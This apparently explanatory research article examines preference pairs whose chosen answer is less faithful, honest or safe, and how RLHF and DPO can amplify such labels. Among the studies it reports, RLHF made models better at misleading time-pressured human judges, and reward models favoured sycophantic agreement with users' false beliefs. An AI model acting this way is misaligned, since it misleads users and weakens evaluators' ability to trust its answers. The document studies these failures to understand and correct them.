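# Preference pairs in which the chosen answer is less honest, less safe or less faithful

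## What a preference pair records, and when its chosen answer is worse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In a later and much shorter stage, people or other models compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This later stage uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and an overall label that shows which answer is better, all things considered. The preferred answer is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer.

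A preference pair uses a single label to cover several qualities. The chosen answer can be more useful than the rejected one but less honest, or easier to read but less faithful to the document it summarises. Training on such a pair rewards the chosen answer's faults as well as its strengths.

### Where pairs come from

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as built by sampling a prompt, then two answers to it, then a label that depends on the prompt and both answers. A lot of later work follows a version of this process that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and dropped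 the ties.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a modest preference counted as much as a strong one.

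By 2026 the annotator is often an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt and having another model score them, using one prompt on helpfulness and one on safety. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building over 100,000 pairs for a small language model. Its developers scored writing samples with their own reward model. For safety pairs, the chosen answer was a refusal that Index SLM itself had written.

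### What training does with a pair

There are two main routes from pairs to a changed model, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out both.

The older route starts with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. To learn scores from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

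P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The developer fits the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting too far from the starting model.

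Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning problem just described has a known best solution: the starting model, with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the whole rescaled to add up to one. Turned around, that equation gives the score of an answer as β times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

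L = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability under the frozen starting model. Minimising L makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

Neither loss has any place for a reason. Both take in the two texts and which one won.

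### An example: two summaries of one report

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a long report on a flood barrier. Summary A is lively and gives the reader what they need, but it includes a sentence stating that the barrier came in under budget, which the report nowhere supports. Summary B keeps to the report and is duller. An annotator scores both from 1 to 5:

| | Helpfulness | Clarity | Faithfulness | Total |
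|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Summary B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Answer A's total is one point higher than the other answer's, so A becomes the chosen answer even though it is less faithful to its source. If the totals were Bradley–Terry scores, about 73 of every 100 annotators would pick A.

Under DPO, π and π₀ are identical at the start of training, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The first update pushes the probability of A up and that of B down. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the update affects every sentence of A, including the one about the budget. Experiments are needed to show whether the model learns a general habit of embellishment from many such pairs.

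Adding up scores is a compensatory rule, under which a large enough gain on one value makes up for a loss on another. The result depends on the weights. If faithfulness counts w times as much as each of the other values, A scores 10 + 3w and B scores 7 + 5w, so B wins when w is above 1.5. Someone who thinks polish should never excuse an invented fact is treating faithfulness as a critical value and wants a noncompensatory rule. Relabelling pairs so that a critical value comes first is based on this kind of rule.

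### Contradicting and uninformative pairs

The scores in the table are value ratings, meaning judgements of an answer on one value alone. A pair is contradicting for a value if the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's is below zero, and uninformative if the difference is exactly zero. The term "contradicting" is meaningful only when the value is named. The two summaries form a contradicting pair for faithfulness, where the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, but the label and the ratings agree on helpfulness and clarity. A dataset's contradiction rate for a value is the share of its pairs that are contradicting for that value.

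Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, apply the same definition to clinicians' comparisons of medical answers. Their second measure, the "non-informativeness" rate, counts every pair in which the chosen answer scores no higher than the rejected one, including contradictions. For harmlessness, the non-informativeness rate is 46.0% and the contradiction rate is 4.0%, so the two answers tie in 42.0% of pairs. Some of these ties may hide small losses in harmlessness, because the scale has only five steps.

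An uninformative pair teaches a model nothing about the value in question, though it can still teach the model a lot about other things. Movva and colleagues make this point about whole datasets. If the two answers in a pair never differ in how secular or traditional they are, for example, no amount of labelling can measure a preference for one over the other.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a related but broader term, calling a pair "conflicting" when at least two objectives favour different answers, whichever answer was chosen. The two summaries would still conflict if the annotator had chosen B, but the pair would not be a contradiction on faithfulness. Counts of conflicting pairs are therefore higher than contradiction rates for a single value, and the two are not interchangeable.

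### Cases that look similar

In some pairs both answers are unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out that in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, the chosen answer is only the safer of the two and is often harmful itself. The ranking is still correct, since the less harmful answer won, so their description of the labels as "effectively inverted" is too strong. But training on such a pair raises the probability of a harmful answer because it was preferred to a worse one. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a paper on repairing safety failures after release, describes a suitable fix, which is to discard any pair whose chosen answer fails an absolute safety threshold. That filter would still miss pairs in which the chosen answer passes the threshold but is less safe than the rejected one.

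Random label error is a separate case. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and lists inattention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes among its sources. When Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one, some found the task confusing and entered the wrong choice. Such a mistake can produce a contradicting pair, because the definition depends only on the ratings, whatever their cause. But these mistakes go in both directions, and a majority vote among several careful annotators removes most of them. A vote doesn't remove a preference that the annotators share, so if ten annotators all think a livelier summary is worth one invented sentence, they will choose A every time.

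A contradiction is between a label and a rating, whereas disagreement is between annotators. Four annotators can all choose A and still produce a contradicting pair, or they can split evenly over two equally faithful summaries without any contradiction. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found diverging choices on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters of taste, such as length or complexity, or underspecified prompts. MultiPref can be checked for both disagreement and contradiction because each annotator gives an overall choice and separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes.

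### Three origins

A contradicting pair can occur because the annotator saw the loss and accepted it, missed it, or was answering a different question.

Labelers are sometimes told to accept a less truthful or less harmless answer. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but reversed the order in the final evaluations because those two values were what they "really care about". Even in the evaluations, labelers were to favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes. The medical comparisons give more direct evidence that people knowingly choose a worse answer, because the clinician who chose an answer also rated both. A clinician who scored the chosen answer lower on harmlessness had noticed the difference when choosing, unless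 the scoring prompted a second look.

Annotators can easily miss that the answer they prefer is worse. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing links that led nowhere. Time pressure has a similar effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers on a question-answering task and a programming task were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model more persuasive but no better at either task, and people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on question answering and 18.3% on programming.

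The third origin involves no error of judgement. For one part of Anthropic's dataset, workers picked the more helpful reply, and for the other part, the more *harmful* one. A developer who treats the helpfulness labels as safety labels will find safe answers among the rejected ones. Kumar and colleagues criticise the dataset for this, but a safe rejected answer doesn't prove a contradiction by itself, because the chosen one may be equally safe. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, the answer ranked more helpful is harmful and the other is not, so a developer who uses only the helpfulness ranking will train on the harmful answer as the chosen one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name, which contains separate rankings of this sort and also single choices in which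 annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. The origin of a contradiction in that dataset depends on which labels the developer loads.

For all three origins, the dataset stores the same record, which is the report with A as chosen and B as rejected. One annotator notices the invented budget sentence in A but prefers A anyway because it is livelier. Another misses the sentence, gives A a 5 for faithfulness, and scores the pair 15 to 12 in A's favor. A third is asked only which summary is more helpful and picks A.

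Each case needs a different remedy. The first annotator already knows what is wrong with the chosen answer, so more time and better training won't help, and the developer has to change the instructions or the rule for combining values. The second annotator's ratings are wrong, so the developer needs a better check of the sentence against the report, and changing the rule won't help. For the same reason, a dataset in which the same person chooses and rates will undercount the losses that people miss. The third annotator did the job correctly, so the developer needs to collect a second label or stop using the first one for a purpose it was never meant for.

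### How easily a rater can see the loss

Raters can easily spot a refusal, but checking facts takes work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how well crowdworkers agreed when marking errors in model outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. The crowdworkers also found fewer factual errors, and fewer misstatements of the request, than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answer sounded confident. A separate group rated overall quality, and factual errors lowered those ratings much less than refusals did. This result fits the first two origins equally well, since the raters may not have minded the errors or may not have noticed them.

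Safety problems are relatively easy to see, at least in openly violent or abusive text. Much other harm depends on how people use the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about that use. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. In specialist fields, even direct harm can be hard to see. A layperson can't tell a dangerous dose from a normal one, which is a good reason to have clinicians rate medical answers.

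A rater can judge faithfulness from the source document alone, but has to check the summary against it line by line. Many people seem to go by their general impression instead. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared human faithfulness labels on four benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five LLM judges. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. The human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts better than they tracked this rule, for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers also checked 78 sentences that every judge had flagged in summaries that people had passed as faithful. Depending on the benchmark, between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unsupported. The sample is small, but summary A, with its single invented sentence, is the kind of summary that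 people passed.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to judge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes it from accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. A model can therefore be honest but mistaken, or say something true while believing it to be false. Ouyang and colleagues said in 2022 that they could not infer their model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Raters who see only the answers have the same problem. When they rate "honesty", they can mostly judge whether the claims are true and whether the tone is more confident than the evidence allows.

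## Theory: how one overall label can reward the worse answer, and how training can amplify it

### What a weighted sum allows

In the flood-barrier example, summary A has a 73% chance of winning when all the values have equal weight. If faithfulness instead has w times the weight of each of the other values, B is the better summary by the annotator's own standard once w exceeds 1.5. But Bradley–Terry choices are noisy, so A still wins 27% of the time at w = 2 and about 5% at w = 3.

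A larger weight makes contradicting pairs rarer, but even without noise it doesn't rule them out, because another pair may have a bigger gain on the other values and a smaller loss of faithfulness. On a five-point scale with two other values, the biggest possible gain is 8 points (from 1 to 5 on both) and the smallest loss of faithfulness is 1 point. So w has to exceed 8 to ensure that the less faithful answer never gets the higher total. With ten other values, w has to exceed 40. Weights this large in effect make the sum a noncompensatory rule.

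The sum also depends on how far apart the points on the scale are. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to AI benchmarks that average several criteria. Averaging assumes that the size of the difference between two scores is meaningful, which may not be true when the ratings only give an order. If a developer had assigned 1 instead of 3 to "contains one unsupported sentence", and lower numbers to anything worse, the order of the faithfulness ratings would be the same, but B would win by 12 to 11.

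Given enough data, a correctly working reward model fitted to such labels reproduces the annotators' trade-off in its scores. Training against those scores can then amplify the trade-off, because it multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and A scores 1 higher than B. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 73% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.1, the odds are e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, and the 27% of annotators who chose B have almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor when the developer fits the reward.

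### When annotators judge by different criteria

So far every annotator has used the same weights. In practice, one may care about accuracy and another about style, or a developer may pool labels from people who answered different questions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers in the set.

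Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score lowers the loss, so the answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average actual win rate.

A third summary shows how this can go wrong. Summary C is livelier than B but contains three invented sentences. Suppose 60% of annotators go by faithfulness and rank the summaries B, A, C, while 40% go by liveliness and rank them A, C, B. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the win rates are:

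| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Summary B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Summary C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Summary A gets the highest score, although most annotators judge by faithfulness and prefer B to A. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, when the real figure is 40%. A scores higher because of the comparisons with C, since every annotator prefers A to C but only 60% prefer B to C. Without C, B would get the highest score.

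*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of an answer can also shift the scores, and language models tend to produce many such copies. This instability is common in real rankings of language models. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and output length, adding one more model could flip the order of two others in 44 of 57 exam subjects.

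Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule, so that answers rank by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here the faithful summary, B, would rank first, since it wins both of its contests. If 60% of annotators chose by liveliness instead, A would win both of its contests, and the stored labels would no longer show that anyone had disagreed.

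Under either rule, a narrow preference and a strong one count the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues show why no method can recover this difference from comparisons alone. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, a second option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so any method that receives only the comparisons must treat the two populations alike. This matters for safety because harm is often rare and severe, as when a dose is convenient for most patients and dangerous for a few.

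#### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels record the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, on each kind of label separately and on both together. They then used the reward models to score 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

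| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scores higher | Agrees with human choice on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness labels cut the helpfulness model's failures by about half, but a quarter of the harmful answers still ranked first. The researchers also tried a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. The best version reduced this share to 13.4%, with helpfulness agreement at 66.2%.

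The labels in this test were partly artificial. In the original data, the prompt usually reveals the criterion, because labelers judged responses to provocative prompts on harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests on helpfulness. A reward model could therefore learn which criterion to apply to each prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but 25.1% is not an estimate of how often a reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels would fail. The researchers also did not train a chatbot against the reward model.

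#### Reversals that no annotator asked for

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so it can rank answers wrongly even when no label contradicts the correct ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements for a voting rule when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. One such requirement is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should score higher. Training has to fit one set of weights to all comparisons at once, and it can rank a unanimously preferred answer below the alternative when the features that separate the two matter little in the rest of the data.

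It is hard to say how often this happens. The original counterexample needs two groups of voters and six carefully placed answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that any finite best fit respects unanimity when there are only three answers, their features don't lie on a line, and the comparisons are complete. But if the developer also limits the size of the weights, one voter and three answers are enough for a violation.

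### How optimisation amplifies a biased reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces one kind of contradiction from the labels to the finished model. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. A pair is a contradicting pair for truthfulness if the chosen answer endorses the false belief and the rejected answer corrects it.

They begin with the reward already fixed. Take a prompt with a false belief in it, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user. Let t be the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/β, so that exp(r/β) becomes exp(t·r). Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

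change = Cov(g, exp(t·r)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the starting model, and Z is the average of exp(t·r) over those answers. If agreeing answers tend to have higher rewards, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. The same formula applies to other properties, such as whether a summary contains an invented sentence. If g = 1 for summaries that do and 0 for other summaries, the formula gives the change in the share of summaries with an invented sentence.

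Because g has only two values, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(t·r) among them, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0. At t = 1 the share of agreement rises to 54%, and at t = 5 to 98%.

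Shapira and colleagues observe that a model confident in its own knowledge barely shifts, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. The shift stays small only under mild optimisation. With the same scores and a starting share of 1%, agreement rises to just under 3% at t = 1 but to 60% at t = 5.

#### The mean-gap condition

When t is small, exp(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, and the change is approximately

t · p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections)

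The difference in brackets is the mean gap. Under weak optimisation, its sign determines whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic. The model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers score higher on average.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose again that every agreeing answer scores 1, but that one correction in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0. Agreement scores 0.8 higher on average, and it still becomes more common at t = 2. By t = 3, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh that advantage and agreement becomes less common. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive sycophantic answers can make agreement more common even when corrections score higher on average.

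#### From biased comparisons to the gap

To find out which labels produce a gap, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction. For each pair, they convert the probability P that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). They measure bias as the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs.

If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean gap. In that model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference between the two scores, and the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. If annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every mixed pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A modest preference is enough for training to push the model in the wrong direction, and the strength of optimisation determines how far it moves.

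But a majority for agreement does not always produce a positive gap. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers win 70% of their contests with corrections, while the other fifth are so plainly wrong that they win only 2%. Agreement wins 56% of the mixed pairs overall, yet its average log-odds of winning are about −0.10, so weak optimisation slightly reduces sycophancy. The effect of training therefore can't be predicted from the contradiction rate alone, because that rate counts the pairs in which the worse answer was chosen but doesn't measure how lopsided the preferences were.

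Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues give a safety margin for that case. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's predictions are off by ε on average, then

mean gap ≥ bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1, a 60% preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap when the average error is 3 percentage points, but not when it is 4. In one constructed set of preferences, the bias towards agreement is 0.316, but the fitted gap is −0.066.

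Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour agreement because they like answers that support the user or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They did not test this conjecture.

#### What public reward models do

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models, which had from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from an existing sycophancy test. Some added a tentative wrong guess to a factual question, and others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first.

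The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher for the direct challenge than for the tentative guess, and similar across the three reward models.

The instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user is probably also warmer and less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may be a reward for style. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it's not obvious what a correction would be.

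A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap, had another model write N answers to each, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This fits the theory, but it's less surprising than it may sound because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. More usefully, the sign of a gap measured on one model's answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another's. The second model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

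All of these measurements start from finished reward models. The researchers did not check how the original annotators chose on mixed pairs, so the link from biased labels to a biased reward rests on the proofs.

#### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the model that stays as close as possible to the normal result of training, on condition that it agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. There is exactly one solution, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a false-belief prompt:

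λ = max(0, (1/t) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the example where agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, λ is 1 at any strength. The penalty exactly cancels the agreeing answers' lead, so the model endorses 30% of false beliefs after training, as it did before. The rate doesn't fall because the condition only rules out an increase.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect false beliefs in prompts and agreement in answers during training. Both are hard when the user only hints at a view, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt also takes too much computation and may not carry over to new prompts, so the paper proposes a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. The paper cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting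 a similar agreement signal from the reward and picking the best of several answers.

### When a few contradicting pairs do no harm

Scattered mistakes are the mildest case. If annotators enter the wrong choice at random on a fraction ε of pairs, every win rate moves towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as ε is below one half. With 10% of labels flipped, a true preference of 73% appears as 68%, and a lead of 1 shrinks to about 0.78. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for hidden context. Under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the context's effect on an answer's value is random and follows the same distribution for every answer. A shared taste for lively summaries breaks this assumption because it raises the value of only some kinds of answer.

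Even random flips do harm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports that the quality of ordinary DPO falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. Flipped labels are also hard to find, at least when the two answers are close. Someone who knows that the true lead in a pair is 1, and who starts out thinking the label is equally likely to be right or flipped, will still judge wrongly 27% of the time from a single label. The paper proposes keeping full weight on every label that matches the fitted model's predictions and reducing the weight of those that strongly contradict them. This suits random errors, but if most annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, the model's predictions will match the sycophantic labels, and the honest ones are more likely to look like mistakes.

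The harm from a given contradiction rate therefore depends on where the contradictions occur. Suppose 10% of a dataset's pairs are mixed pairs on false-belief prompts, and annotators choose the agreeing answer in 60% of them. The overall contradiction rate is only 6%, but the reward is still 0.41 higher for the agreeing answer whenever a user is wrong. Now suppose every pair is mixed and annotators choose the agreeing answer 6% of the time on each. The contradiction rate is again 6%, but the reward is 2.75 higher for the correcting answer.

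In the first dataset, the other 90% of pairs contain no choice between agreement and correction, so under the theory's assumptions they can't narrow the gap. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so pairs that reward factual accuracy could narrow the gap and pairs that reward warmth could widen it.

By the same arithmetic, the medical comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues studied look fairly benign. Leaving out ties, the chosen answer is the more harmful one in only about 7% of their pairs. Training on the data should still favour safer answers if these pairs are spread evenly, but if they cluster on one drug or one kind of patient, it could make the model worse on those questions.

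Good average accuracy doesn't rule out such clusters. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that have a low error on their own data but still lead to a bad policy, mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards answers that the data hardly covered. A low enough error guarantees a good result even in the worst case. But Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions on which the result is bad, and that similar problems persist with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

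In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider users with different preferences and calculate the ratio of the best average utility a model could have delivered to what the trained model delivers. For both RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices follow their own utilities. If the developer samples the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, the worst-case ratio has no upper limit. These results concern average utility, so a model could do well by this standard and still fail on a critical value.

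None of these results provides the numbers for a real dataset. Calculating the bias measure of Shapira and colleagues requires knowing which answers are worse on the value in question and how likely annotators are to prefer them. With one label per pair, the observed share preferring the worse answer is either 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are infinite. Estimating them takes several annotators per pair or a model that pools similar pairs. Separate value ratings identify the pairs in which one answer is worse and show how often that answer was chosen, but they don't solve this estimation problem.

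## Counts from datasets that rate each value separately

The simplest way to count contradicting pairs is to have one person choose between two answers and also rate both answers on each value. Elhassan and colleagues did this with data from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare two models' answers to a medical question without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also score both answers on a list of criteria, from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) through 0 (mixed) to +2 (strong). More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries contributed 26,804 comparisons of 13 models, and the count of contradictions covers 5,168 of those comparisons, about a fifth. The researchers use the comparisons to evaluate models and don't train on them, but each record has the same form as a training pair.

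### What the clinicians chose

| Criterion | Pairs | Chosen answer worse | Equal | Chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 3,807 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

These four rates imply that the chosen answer is worse on at least one criterion in between 4.0% and about 11% of pairs. The figure is 4.0% if the harmlessness contradictions include all the others, and about 11% if no pair is a contradiction on two criteria. Answers that fail on accuracy or harmlessness tend to score low on the other criteria too, so the overlap is probably large and the true figure well below 11%.

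Some of these contradictions are much more serious than others, but the published rates count them all equally. Picking a +1 answer over a +2 answer, when both are acceptable, counts the same as picking a dangerous −2 answer over a good +1 answer.

### Is preference a poor proxy for safety?

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that it is, and say so in their title. But their results for single pairs are mostly evidence against this. Excluding ties, the more harmless answer was chosen about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97%.

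The researchers put more weight on the ties. Between 39% and 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, went to an answer that scored no higher than its rival, and 19.8% went to an answer with no advantage on any of the safety criteria. The winner of a comparison is strictly more harmless only 54% of the time, which matters to anyone who reads a win as evidence of safety. But when two answers are equally harmless, there is no safer one to choose.

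The title has stronger support when whole models are compared. The model that clinicians preferred most had a failing harmlessness score, −1 or lower, on 18.0% of its answers, against 7.2% for a model that the researchers describe as more conservative. A model can rank high in preference and still fail often, even if no preference contradicts the harmlessness scores. Clinicians gave failing harmlessness scores to 22% of answers on shorter case descriptions and 37% on longer ones, so many pairs probably contained two failing answers. The less bad answer wins such a pair and raises its model's rank.

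It is less clear that preference and safety are negatively related. The model with the 7.2% failure rate ranks second in preference. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and safety across models, but the figures in its table give about −0.06. Among short answers, preference correlated positively with accuracy (0.62) and harmlessness (0.25), while among long answers the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14.

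Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, drew the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons on the same platform. The paper uses a smaller snapshot of MOOVE, so it is not an independent replication.

#### The uneven mix of cases

The gap between 18.0% and 7.2% is hard to interpret because different models answered different questions. Clinicians gave failing harmlessness scores to 24.4% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but to only 1.4% of answers about reproductive health. Two equally safe models that failed at these rates could show the whole gap just because they were asked different mixes of questions. If all their questions were about these two topics, a model with 72% electrocardiogram questions would fail 18.0% of the time, and a model with 25% would fail 7.2% of the time.

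The real mix is unlikely to be this lopsided. Elhassan and colleagues warn that specialties chose models to suit their own work, and that models able to read images received complex cases more often. Images appeared in 11.5% of the contributions. On electrocardiograms, 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, which may reflect models' ability to read an image more than their medical judgement.

This problem affects the contradiction rate less, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. But the paper reports contradictions only as totals, without the breakdown by specialty that would reveal any clusters.

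### How much length, clarity and completeness explain

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' votes from three groups of features. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when a statistical model predicts no better than a constant guess and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect.

| Features used to predict the vote | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
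| Refusal and escalation (such as sending the patient to a specialist) | 0.0002 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| All of the above | 0.731 |

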